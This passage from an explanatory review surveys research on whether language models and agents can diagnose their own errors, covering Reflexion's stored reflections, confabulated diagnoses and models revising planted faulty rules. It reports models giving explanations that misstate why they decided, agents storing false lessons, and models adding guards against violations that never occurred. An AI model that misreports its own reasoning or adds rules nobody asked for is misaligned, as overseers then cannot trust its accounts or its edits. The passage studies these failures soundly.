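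Gemma was better at judging answers it hadn't written than its own, even when these were plausible substitutes. This suggests that it has more trouble recognizing its own errors, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model's own wrong answers are the ones to which it had assigned the highest probability.

None of this shows that a model has more information about its own errors than another model does. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or that of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, probes using another model's activity generally worked about as well.

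Much of that was because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on factual questions, so a sign that one model will fail is usually a sign that the other will too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one model got right. On factual questions of this kind, a model's own activity predicted its success better, by about 5 percent. On maths there was still no advantage. This makes sense if the private information is about which facts a particular model can recall, while any model that reads a maths problem can tell how hard it is.

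An outsider's greater knowledge can outweigh this small advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, probably because Qwen more often knew the right answer. But an outsider can share the model's weaknesses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

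### Explaining its own decisions

Predicting success is different from giving reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the reasons a model gives for its decisions help others predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and asked each for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

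gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. The models' actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

The more important comparison replaced each explanation with one from a model that had made the same decision but belonged to another family. The table shows averages across the top three models in each family.

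| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from models rereading their private reasoning, but Gemma 3, which doesn't produce private reasoning, also had a small advantage. An outsider's explanation still gave 88 to 95 percent of the same benefit in each family, so most of what made the explanations useful was evidently available to anyone who saw the case and the decision.

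For about 6 to 15 percent of the models' explanations, all five predictors then made a wrong prediction. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

Most of the decisions in the experiment were not known mistakes. A model might describe its usual criteria fairly well and still be unable to explain what went wrong when it departs from them.

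### Explaining a wrong guess after seeing the answer

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked models to explain their errors. Six models had to match three texts to the students who wrote them, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Each student had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about hockey tickets. Lee then told the models who had written each text and asked what had led to their choices.

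The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models received no background about the texts. The last column also includes sessions with background information or a hint.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
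| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model. It was also the most confident and the least accurate, though only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o. Lee concludes that a fluent account of a bias is not a sign of good judgment.

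That conclusion about judgment is fair, but the diagnosis could still be right. A model that relies heavily on stereotypes should mention them often when it explains its mistakes. DeepSeek V4 also had more mistakes to explain than most models, although GPT-4o had nearly as many and mentioned stereotypes only twice. The count is crude because it includes any explanation containing "stereotyp-", whatever the sentence says.

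Each session started fresh, so DeepSeek V4 couldn't carry an explanation over to its next guess. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the models learn from their explanations.

Another part of Lee's study tests the diagnosis more directly. In some sessions, Lee added a sentence reminding the model that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. A developer could easily have written this rule from DeepSeek V4's explanations. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 percent, while DeepSeek V4's went from 23 to 18 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4's explanation may have been incomplete, or it may have correctly identified a habit that was too strong for one sentence to change. With only three texts on one subject, we can't tell which.

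### Sensing an error without knowing the cause

Drawing on memory research, Kumaran and colleagues compare the internal signal in Gemma to recognition. A person may realize that a name is wrong without being able to recall the right one. The signal reflects how well the answer seems to fit the question, and a poor fit can have many causes.

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and its internal activity shows doubt. The model may have confused the capital with the largest city, or misread the question as asking for the largest city. The two errors call for different rules, but the level of doubt could be the same for both.

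Models can even reach the right answer despite an error in their reasoning that they haven't identified. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 models gave the right final answer to 55 to 78 percent of school maths problems but left a planted error in their reasoning uncorrected. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent of problems, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43 percent. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the small models sometimes wrote that they had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

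A model therefore seems slightly better than an outsider at judging whether it can answer a factual question, but worse at identifying a faulty claim in its own reasoning. It is still unknown whether a model is any better than an outsider at knowing why it went wrong. To find out, researchers would need to have both explain the same real errors, then remove each stated cause and see which errors stop.

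## Agents that store a false diagnosis

Some agents store explanations of their past failures and read them before the next attempt, so a false explanation can mislead an agent repeatedly. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) introduced the best-known design of this kind, and later researchers have searched its public logs for false explanations.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion changes nothing inside the language model, so everything the agent learns is text in its prompt. In AlfWorld, the simulation of household chores that BenchTrace also uses, the loop has four steps:

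1. The agent receives a task and acts one step at a time. The simulation answers each action with a line of text, which is "Nothing happens" if the action was impossible.
2. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds, gets stuck repeating an action, or takes more than 30 actions.
3. After a failure, the language model reads the record of the attempt along with its earlier reflections. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next. Its prompt includes two examples of failed attempts with good reflections.
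4. The simulation returns to its starting state, and the agent tries again with up to three of its reflections in the prompt.

The agent solved 63 percent of 134 tasks on its first attempt and 97 percent within 12 attempts. An agent that retried without reflecting reached 75 percent. On 100 HotpotQA questions, where the agent could search Wikipedia, Reflexion raised accuracy from 32 to 54 percent over seven attempts, while retrying without reflecting did not raise it. In both cases, the only evaluation the agent received was whether each attempt had succeeded.

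Reflection didn't help on every task. Shinn and colleagues stopped an experiment with WebShop, a simulated online store, after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving or producing useful reflections. For programming, they had the agent write its own unit tests, small checks that run the code on particular inputs. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 percent with neither tests nor reflection, 52 percent with reflection alone and 68 percent with both. The last two results each differ from the first by only four problems, but they fit the earlier finding that models revise badly when they can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

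### A wrong diagnosis followed by success

In one of the paper's examples, a correct result followed a wrong diagnosis, as in the gift-bag problem from the 2023 self-correction experiment. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug and then went looking for a lamp. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found one there and tried twice to switch it on.

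In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues describe this as the agent recognizing a flaw in the order of its plan. But the agent took the mug first both times, so the order can't explain why only the second attempt succeeded. The first attempt failed because the agent lost track of where the lamp was, and the note about desk 1 probably fixed that. A developer who turned the stated cause into a rule would tell agents to find the tool before the object, and the successful retry would seem to confirm the rule.

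### Measuring repeated reflections

Shinn and colleagues published the logs of their runs. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalysed one run, in which the agent had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 household tasks. They identify the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the original paper names GPT-3. The agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection in 50 of the tasks.

Dixit and colleagues first measured how often the agent repeated itself:

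reflection repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ all reflections after the first

Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory "frozen" if at least half of the reflections after the first are near-copies of earlier ones. A reflection counts as a near-copy if a standard text-comparison program rates its similarity to any earlier reflection at 0.85 or more, where 1 means identical. For example, if an agent writes five reflections and the third and fifth nearly copy the first, two of the four later reflections are near-copies, so the memory is frozen.

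By this measure, 16 of the 50 tasks (32 percent) had frozen memory. These tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81. Some of that correlation is built into the measure, because an agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection and can't have repeated itself, while each further failure adds a reflection that might match an earlier one.

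A repeated reflection may also be correct, since an agent can identify its mistake and still be unable to do better. Dixit and colleagues therefore checked whether the reflections named the object in the task. None of the 121 reflections from the 16 tasks with frozen memory named it.

In the most striking case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulation had stated the correct task at the start of every attempt. In some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for false memories that a person sincerely believes.

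### Whether a bare "fail" explains it

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false diagnoses to the feedback. A household task can take 30 actions, and a verdict of "fail" doesn't identify which one was wrong. The model still has to write a diagnosis, so it makes up a plausible one. That diagnosis is then included in the prompts for the next attempt and the next reflection.

The three-reflection limit should eventually remove a false diagnosis from the prompt. An independent review of the code, also titled *Reflexion*, points out that the program has no other way to withdraw a misleading plan. If each new reflection copies the last one, the false diagnosis stays in the prompt despite the limit.

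As evidence, Dixit and colleagues compared tasks with different kinds of feedback. Unit tests are more informative than a verdict of right or wrong because they show which input produced the wrong result.

| Tasks | Feedback | Frozen memory |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Online shopping | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| Python problems | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

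The paper also lists 46 of 100 HotpotQA questions as frozen, but those are just the questions the agent never got right, so they don't belong in the comparison.

The difference between chores and programming could be due to chance, because there were only 23 programming problems. The two kinds of task with the same feedback differ far more, which suggests that the task matters a good deal. Unit tests didn't always prevent repetition. On one problem about finding where a polynomial equals zero, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times, blaming how the code updated its search limits, and never identified the input that made the code fail.

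The explanation also fits the mug case poorly. An agent that doesn't know which step failed might blame the wrong action, but this agent didn't need feedback to know that the object was a mug. AlfWorld also gives some feedback on individual steps by printing "Nothing happens" after each impossible action, and those lines were in the agent's log when it wrote its reflections. At least part of the problem must be that the model didn't use information it already had.

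### Extracting the failed actions by program

Dixit and colleagues propose a repair that relies on those same lines. A simple program searches the log for actions that returned "Nothing happens" and for actions repeated in a loop. It lists them in the reflection prompt, so the model no longer chooses the evidence for its diagnosis. The model still has to explain each listed failure and write a new plan.

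They tested this on the 16 tasks with frozen memory, along with three alternatives. In the first, they wiped the memory before every attempt. In the second, the agent had to quote the failed step, give a cause and name exact objects in its new plan. The third was ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each version had ten attempts per task.

| Version | Tasks solved | Reflections naming the right object |
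|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, memory wiped | 2 of 16 | no reflections |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, must quote the failed step | 2 of 16 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, failures extracted by program | 3 of 16 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 of 16 | 100% |

When the prompt listed the extracted failures, the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved one additional task, which was to examine another mug with a desk lamp. The agent had been following a search plan for a different room layout. Once its prompt listed the action that had had no effect, it looked for another lamp and solved the task in four trials.

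The rise from 0 to 86 percent doesn't necessarily show that the model understood the failure any better. The new prompt restates the task, which includes the name of the object, and tells the model to name exact objects, so the model could name the mug just by following these instructions. Dixit and colleagues didn't test a prompt that restated the task but left out the extracted failures, which would have separated the effects of the two.

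When the prompt included the failing test and the type of error, all 18 new reflections on the four programming problems with frozen memory mentioned the error. But the agent solved two of the four problems, the same number as before. It failed one it had previously solved. According to the results table, it solved another for the first time on its first attempt, before writing any reflection, although the text lists that problem as a failure.

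The average repetition rate on these problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44 only because it includes zeros for two problems the agent solved without reflecting. Dixit and colleagues count the lower average as a success. On the two problems where the agent did reflect, it now repeated reflections that mentioned the right error, and the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and from 0.50 to 1.00 on the other.

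### Naming the object is a narrow test

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still give the wrong cause. The desk-lamp reflection from 2023 did this. An agent that writes "I tried to use it without walking over to it first" may also have found the real cause without naming any object. The tomato reflections are better evidence of a false belief because they name a different object.

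GPT-4o-mini's results show that the measure is a poor indicator of success. All 142 of its reflections named the right object, but it solved the same two tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved without memory, and its average repetition rate was 0.53.

Some of its failures were unrelated to the object. It wrote its reflections as numbered lists, with items such as "Clarify Task Requirements", and in one task it entered such items as actions for nine attempts in a row. Each time, the simulation returned "Nothing happens". When Dixit and colleagues gave it the extracted failures, it wrote "check shelf 1 for book", although the simulation accepts only commands like "go to shelf 1", and it looped for 47 steps. The best models of late 2026 may not make either kind of mistake.

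### Did the stored reflections do any harm?

Dixit and colleagues use the runs with wiped memory to show that the false reflections caused failures. Without memory, the agent solved 2 of the 16 tasks in 1 trial, whereas it had needed 7 and 8 trials in the original run. It still failed the other 14 after 10 trials, so the researchers conclude that those tasks were beyond its ability.

Two tasks are little evidence, and the comparison may not be sound. If "1 trial" means the first attempt, memory can't explain the difference, because a Reflexion agent also starts each task with an empty memory. But "1 trial" may instead mean the first retry, which would fit GPT-4o-mini's 142 reflections (ten for each of its 14 unsolved tasks and one for each of the two it solved). The comparison would then make sense, but the paper reports only one rerun per task, and a restarted agent can succeed by luck,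 as some did in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop.

The original results are a bigger problem. The results table reports that standard Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks, but it also lists 2 to 14 trials for each task. These add up to 121, the total number of reflections. The agent writes one reflection after each failure and had up to 15 attempts, so if a task has only two reflections, the agent presumably solved it on the third attempt. If so, it solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. The 2023 paper supports this reading because it reports four tasks unsolved after 12 attempts, and exactly four of the trial counts are 12 or higher.

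The agent with the supposedly harmful memory would then have solved 12 tasks in ten attempts, and the agent without memory only two. This doesn't prove that the memory helped, since the reruns may have used a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo or a slightly different setup, but it does make the reruns and the original logs a poor basis for judging the effect of memory. A better test would continue the same failed first attempt many times, with and without the reflection.

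If the agent solved most of the tasks linked to the 121 reflections, it did so with notes that never mentioned the object it needed. It may have ignored the notes, or the notes may have been matched to the wrong tasks. Reflexion's code files each note under a task number, while Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of a game file. If the numbering differed between the two, notes about a tomato task could appear to belong to a mug task. The paper doesn't report a check for this, but reading the task description at the top of each log would show whether the notes were mismatched.

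*Honest Lying* shows that an agent's reflections can become repetitive and describes some that look badly wrong, but it gives little evidence that false reflections kept the agent from succeeding.

### Lessons that prevent their own correction

A Reflexion agent returns to the same task, where a false lesson has a chance to fail visibly. Other agents carry lessons from one task to the next. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of such memories. If an agent wrongly concludes that a certain request to an outside service always fails, it stops making that request and never sees it succeed. Du's example is hypothetical, but the logic is sound. It applies mainly to lessons about what to avoid, because an agent that follows a false lesson recommending an action will get some evidence from the result.

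Dixit and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in ExpeL, though they didn't test this. ExpeL extracts general rules from many runs and applies them to every new task, so a false rule could affect all of them, whereas a false reflection in Reflexion affects only one task.

Some evidence suggests that stored errors spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrieve a faulty record, follow it and store the result as a new record. When the experimenters added noise to the initial memory of a driving agent, its performance fell sharply within 500 runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects later behaviour from one that the agent writes into a new lesson. In the second case, deleting the original record no longer removes the error.

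The risk is greater when the agent also judges whether it succeeded. In Reflexion's household tasks, the simulation determined this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent that judges its own runs stores experiences that are consistent with each other but wrong. One proposed remedy is to have different models do the task and write the lesson, and to store the lesson only if the models agree.

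Du suggests requiring the agent to cite specific events for each lesson, such as three occasions on which the service failed. This requirement would probably have stopped the tomato reflections if the agent was working on a mug task. It might not have stopped the desk-lamp reflection, because the agent had looked for the mug first and then failed. Du also suggests checking lessons against known facts, challenging them with counterexamples, and letting them expire if nothing confirms them.

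*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing each lesson before storing it permanently. In its preliminary experiments, lessons written freely after a run often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks where they shouldn't apply, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Choosing lessons only because they improved the original task let errors build up in memory. The method therefore adds each lesson temporarily and tests it on cases it is meant to help, cases just outside its scope, and older cases from the agent's archive. The agent keeps or refines the lesson only if the results support it.

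## When the cause is known because it was planted

The reflections about a tomato look false, but nobody can be certain why those attempts failed, because logs record failures, not their causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a working system. If the system then fails where it used to succeed, they know the cause and can check a diagnosis against it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, planted faults in 297 successful runs by a coding agent. They replayed each run to check that it still succeeded, then changed a single step, for example by corrupting a command, and replayed it again. Another model diagnosed 1,354 of the runs that now failed. Its first guess at the kind of fault was right 62.0 percent of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9 percent of the time. Because the model was diagnosing another system's runs, the result doesn't show whether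 models can diagnose their own errors.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) planted wrong rules in a model's instructions. The same model then had to explain its failures and rewrite the instructions, so the experiment covers every step from the mistake to the rewritten rule.

### The planted rules

The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It answered 180 reasoning questions, 30 from each of six categories, while following a short set of instructions (a "playbook" in the paper). The clean playbook's instructions were to reason briefly, finish with a line beginning "Answer:" and give the option letter for multiple-choice questions. The model got 79.4 percent of the questions right with this playbook.

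Rong He then added three wrong rules, and accuracy fell to 53.3 percent.

| Planted rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Round arithmetic results to the nearest ten | Arithmetic accuracy fell from 80 to 27 percent |
| Write counts in words | Counting accuracy fell from 90 to 0 percent |
| Answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return" | None, because the model ignored the rule |

The model now failed 84 questions. It answered 57 of them correctly with the clean playbook, and Rong He attributes 51 of those 57 failures to the first two rules. As a group, these failures have a known cause in the interventional sense, since they disappear when the rules are removed. That doesn't prove that a rule was the only cause of each failure.

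For each revision, the model received its playbook, one randomly drawn question it had answered incorrectly, its full response and the correct answer. The prompt asked it to diagnose what went wrong in a few sentences and write an improved playbook. The new playbook had to stay general, leave out the specific problem and its answer, and preserve the "final-answer format rules". Rong He then scored each new playbook on all 180 questions.

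### Directedness

A new playbook might repair the failure that prompted it because the model learned something from that failure. It might also be better all round, or just different enough to get some other questions right. To separate these possibilities, Rong He measures directedness:

directedness = repair of the failure shown − average repair of the other failures

Repair is 1 if the model now answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

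In an invented example, a playbook leads to 11 failures. The rounding rule caused five of them, and the other six are unrelated to it. The model sees one of the five, in which it answered −40 to 47 − 84 instead of −37. The table shows three possible revisions.

| Revision | Failure shown | Other failures repaired | Directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rounding rule | Repaired | 4 of 10 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
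| Adds "47 − 84 is −37" | Repaired | 0 of 10 | 1 − 0 = 1.0 |
| Adds "check your work" | Not repaired | 2 of 10 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

Storing the answer produces higher directedness than removing the cause. High directedness therefore shows that the revision responded to the failure the model saw, but not that the model identified the cause. Low directedness doesn't show that the model missed the cause, either. If the rounding rule had caused all 11 failures, deleting it would repair them all, and directedness would be 1 − 1 = 0.

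The failure the model saw, called the target, was drawn at random. If seeing it made no difference, the probability that a revision repaired it would therefore equal the share of all failures that revision repaired. For the first revision in the table, that would be 5 out of 11, or 45 percent. Adding these probabilities over many revisions gives the number of targets expected to be repaired by chance.

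Revisions of the clean playbook repaired 14 of 27 targets (51.9 percent), compared with 7.6 expected by chance, and 27.4 percent of other failures. Revisions of the playbook with the planted rules repaired 60.7 percent of targets and 24.4 percent of other failures. Both differences are too large to be chance, so the model responded to the failures it saw.

But it sometimes made the wrong revision. One revision copied "Answer: 11" into the playbook, despite the instruction to leave answers out. More often, revisions of the clean playbook contained advice that sounded general but was based on the trap in one question. These revisions repaired other failures in the target's category only 3.6 points more often than failures in other categories, a difference that could be due to chance. With the planted rules, the difference was 21.1 points, as expected if many failures in a category have the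 same cause.

### How the model explained the two rules

In 18 revisions, the model saw a failure that one of the two effective rules had caused. None of its 18 diagnoses stated that a rule was wrong.

Six of these failures came from the rounding rule, and in five of them the model wrote that it had applied the rule when the question didn't call for it. One diagnosis was that the assistant "incorrectly applied the rounding rule by rounding -37 to -40". Strictly speaking, this is false, because the rule covered every arithmetic result and the model had followed it correctly. But the diagnosis did identify the behaviour that had to stop. The new playbooks told the model to round only when a question explicitly asked for it. All five repaired the target and neutralized the rule, meaning they repaired at least half of the failures it had caused.

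The other 12 failures came from the rule about writing counts in words. Seven of the 12 diagnoses mentioned that rule, but six of those seven wrongly stated that the model hadn't followed it. None of the 12 revisions neutralized the rule, and two stated it more firmly.

The numbers are small. The 18 revisions came from only 15 different questions, four of them for the rounding rule. A single coder classified the diagnoses. One part of the paper identifies the coder as an AI assistant, but the closing statement says Rong He did the classification personally. The finding that no revision neutralized the number-words rule comes from the scores, so it doesn't depend on the coding.

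### "Five" instead of "5"

Pieced together from the paper's examples, a typical failure under the number-words rule went as follows:

1. The playbook tells the model to write the final count in words.
2. The model counts the fruits in a question correctly and ends with "Answer: five".
3. The scoring program expects "5" and marks the answer wrong.
4. The model reads the playbook, its response and the correct answer. It writes that it counted correctly but broke the rule that a count must be in words.
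5. The new playbook keeps the rule or makes it stricter.

The model was right that it had counted correctly, so the problem had to be the form of the answer. But it reversed the two forms, even though the prompt included both its response, which contained the word, and the correct answer, which contained the digit. It seems to have assumed that the playbook was right, so a wrong answer must have broken one of the playbook's rules.

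This misattribution leads to a worse rule, "always write counts in words", which strengthens the instruction that caused the errors. A correct diagnosis would lead to "write counts as digits" or to deleting the instruction, and either would fix the failures. Accuracy on the counting questions was already zero, but the original rule had also caused some wrong answers about coloured objects, and a stricter version could cause more. At the next failure, the model's input would again include "five" marked wrong, now with a firmer instruction to write it.

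"Five" is a good answer to the question, and only the scoring program rejected it. The model also had no information showing that someone had planted the rule, and a developer might have wanted counts in words. That could justify keeping the rule, but it doesn't justify the claim that the answer had broken it.

The prompt may have contributed too. It required the model to keep the final-answer format rules, and an instruction to write counts in words is arguably one of those. To test this, Rong He generated two new revisions for each of the 15 questions, one under the original prompt and one under a relaxed prompt. The relaxed prompt required the model to keep only the "Answer:" line and allowed it to drop any other rule, including rules about how to write the answer, that conflicted with the correct answer.

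| Planted rule | Neutralized, original prompt | Neutralized, relaxed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Write counts in words | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Round to the nearest ten | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

There were too few cases to rule out a moderate effect from the relaxed wording. But the wording nearly specified what the model should look for, and the number-words rule still remained in 10 of 11 playbooks.

Much stronger models also have trouble telling a wrong instruction from one that an agent ignored. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own "skills", files of instructions for a kind of task. A separate judge model, which didn't know whether a run had succeeded, labeled each instruction as followed, not followed or irrelevant to the run. GPT-5.5 then used the labels to revise its skills for 52 tasks it had failed. It solved 24 of them within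 five revisions, compared with 19 when it had the full record of each run but no labels. In three more runs, it solved an average of 22.0 tasks using the final skills revised with labels and 17.0 using those revised without them.

The labels changed which instructions GPT-5.5 edited. With the labels, its first revision changed 51.9 percent of the instructions it had failed to follow, compared with 25.0 percent without them. Each skill was revised and tested on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revised skills would help on other tasks.

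A correct label would have contradicted the diagnosis in the "five" case. It would have shown that the model followed the rule and still failed, which is a reason to suspect the rule. A judge can also make mistakes, but checking whether an answer contains a word or a digit is easier than explaining why the answer is wrong.

### What the revisions did to accuracy

Rong He compared revisions the model based on a failure with revisions it made knowing only that one category was weak and revisions it made without any evidence. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the number of revisions that improved on the original playbook.

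| Evidence the model received | Change, planted rules | Improved | Change, clean playbook | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure with the correct answer | +5.4 | 21 of 28 | −19.0 | 4 of 27 |
| Name of a weak category | −1.2 | 3 of 6 | −38.4 | 0 of 6 |
| None | −12.4 | 1 of 4 | −35.4 | 0 of 3 |

Even the gain of 5.4 points is modest, since the planted rules had lowered the model's score by 26.1 points and deleting them would have reversed the whole drop.

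The condition for gaining from a revised answer also applies to revised instructions. When the model revised a playbook after seeing a failure, it repaired similar shares of its errors with both playbooks, 25 percent with the planted rules and 28 percent with the clean one. But it had 84 errors to repair with the planted rules and only 37 with the clean playbook. It also broke 11 percent of its right answers with the planted rules and 31 percent with the clean playbook. On average, revising the playbook with planted rules repaired about 21 errors and broke 11 right answers, while revising the clean one repaired 10 and broke 44.

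The clean revisions would have lowered accuracy by about 3 points even if they had made only 11 percent of the right answers wrong.

The model did even worse when it saw no particular failure. Much of the harm must therefore have come from rewriting the playbook, and seeing a concrete failure seems to have limited how much of it the model changed. Consistent with this, the model removed the ignored navigation rule in only 1 of the 28 revisions based on a failure, but in all four based on no evidence.

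Models may also write rules when nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave five models a prompt that referred to "failing games" and records of a board game in which every move was legal. In 15 of 60 runs, the model added a guard against a violation that had never occurred, usually in response to players moving to the same square more than once. No such guard appeared in 60 runs on records without that pattern. One model accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. These guards changed no results because nothing triggered them, whereas the revisions of the clean playbook often altered instructions that the model needed.

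### The line that controlled the answer format

Most of the damage to the clean playbook involved one such instruction. Both playbooks contained a line telling the model to reason in under 150 words, use no headings and finish with "Answer:" and the answer. The scoring program looked for that final line and cut responses off at 512 tokens. A playbook that encouraged longer reasoning or a different ending could therefore cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

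When the playbook contained a planted rule, the model usually edited that rule and left the format line alone. It usually rewrote all of the clean playbook, which contained no wrong rule, even though the prompt had told it to keep the format rules.

| Playbook | Format line | Revisions | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Kept word for word | 9 | −4.9 points |
| Clean | Rewritten | 18 | −26.0 points |
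| Planted rules | Kept word for word | 24 | +6.4 points |
| Planted rules | Rewritten | 4 | −0.4 points |

If every revision of the clean playbook had lost only 4.9 points, the average loss would have been about three-quarters smaller, which suggests that rewriting the line accounts for that share of the loss. This estimate may be too high, because the model chose whether to keep the line, and revisions that changed it may also have made more harmful changes elsewhere.

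Rong He rescored the responses, first letting the model continue those that the limit had cut off, which reduced the average loss from 19.0 to 14.7 points. Accepting answers in other formats as well reduced it to 9.8. By this estimate, about half of the loss came from length and format. Of the answers that the revisions broke, 42 percent had simply become different answers.

A developer could prevent the format errors by keeping the answer format out of the text the model can edit. The remaining loss is harder to prevent because it comes from advice that helps with one question but misleads the model on others.

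### The second experiment

The first experiment tested each playbook on the same questions that had supplied the failures. For the second, Rong He wrote the analysis plan before collecting the data, added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and held out 240 questions. This time the model couldn't edit the answer format.

The main comparison was between how often a model repaired a target failure after seeing that failure and how often it did so after seeing another failure from the same category. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20.0 percentage points higher when it had seen the target failure (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

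Planting faults was difficult. Rong He tried ten wrong rules, and only the rounding rule lowered accuracy enough in both models. The models did not follow rules that contradicted what they had learned, such as one that treated a week as six days. The second experiment therefore has no equivalent of the number-words rule, and the evidence for the misattribution in the "five" case comes from one model in one experiment.

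When the playbook contained the rounding rule, Qwen3-4B's revisions raised accuracy on the held-out questions by 2.2 to 4.4 points, depending on the condition. With the clean playbook, the revisions lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points. This drop is far smaller than the 19.0-point drop in the first experiment, which supports the idea that changes to the format line caused much of that earlier drop. But the playbooks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that line.

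Even without seeing a relevant failure, Qwen3-4B repaired the planted fault more often when it could edit only the section that contained it. The new playbook had a separate section for each category. After seeing an unrelated failure, the model repaired 8 percent of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had spoiled if it could rewrite the whole playbook, and 65 percent if it could edit only the arithmetic section. That section apparently contained nothing except the planted rule, so there was little else to change. The restriction in effect revealed where the fault was, and the model didn't need to diagnose a rounding error to remove it.

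Testing each revision before keeping it also helped. In a series of eight revisions, Qwen3-4B kept a new playbook only if accuracy on a separate set of questions didn't fall. With the planted-rule playbook as the starting point, held-out accuracy rose by an average of 14.5 points when the model could rewrite everything and 13.3 when it edited one section at a time. With the clean playbook, the gains were only 0.4 and 0.6 points. Repeated testing eventually led to the removal of the rounding rule and prevented most of the harm to the clean playbook.

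A playbook or program can contain a shared fault that nobody planted. In another part of the experiment, Qwen3-4B answered questions about a simulated shop by writing short programs using a small library of functions. Even with the correct library, its programs repeatedly compared dollars with cents and passed dates in the wrong format. Revisions based on these failures raised held-out accuracy by 9.8 points when the experimenter also pointed the model to the right function or instruction. Whole groups of questions failed for the same reason, so seeing another failure from the group was as useful as seeing the target failure.

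The clean playbook's losses are better explained by the lack of a shared cause that the model could edit than by the idea that revising a working system is always harmful. Rong He is careful about this explanation because the experiments didn't isolate the effect of shared causes. The clean playbook also started with higher accuracy and a different mix of errors.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs

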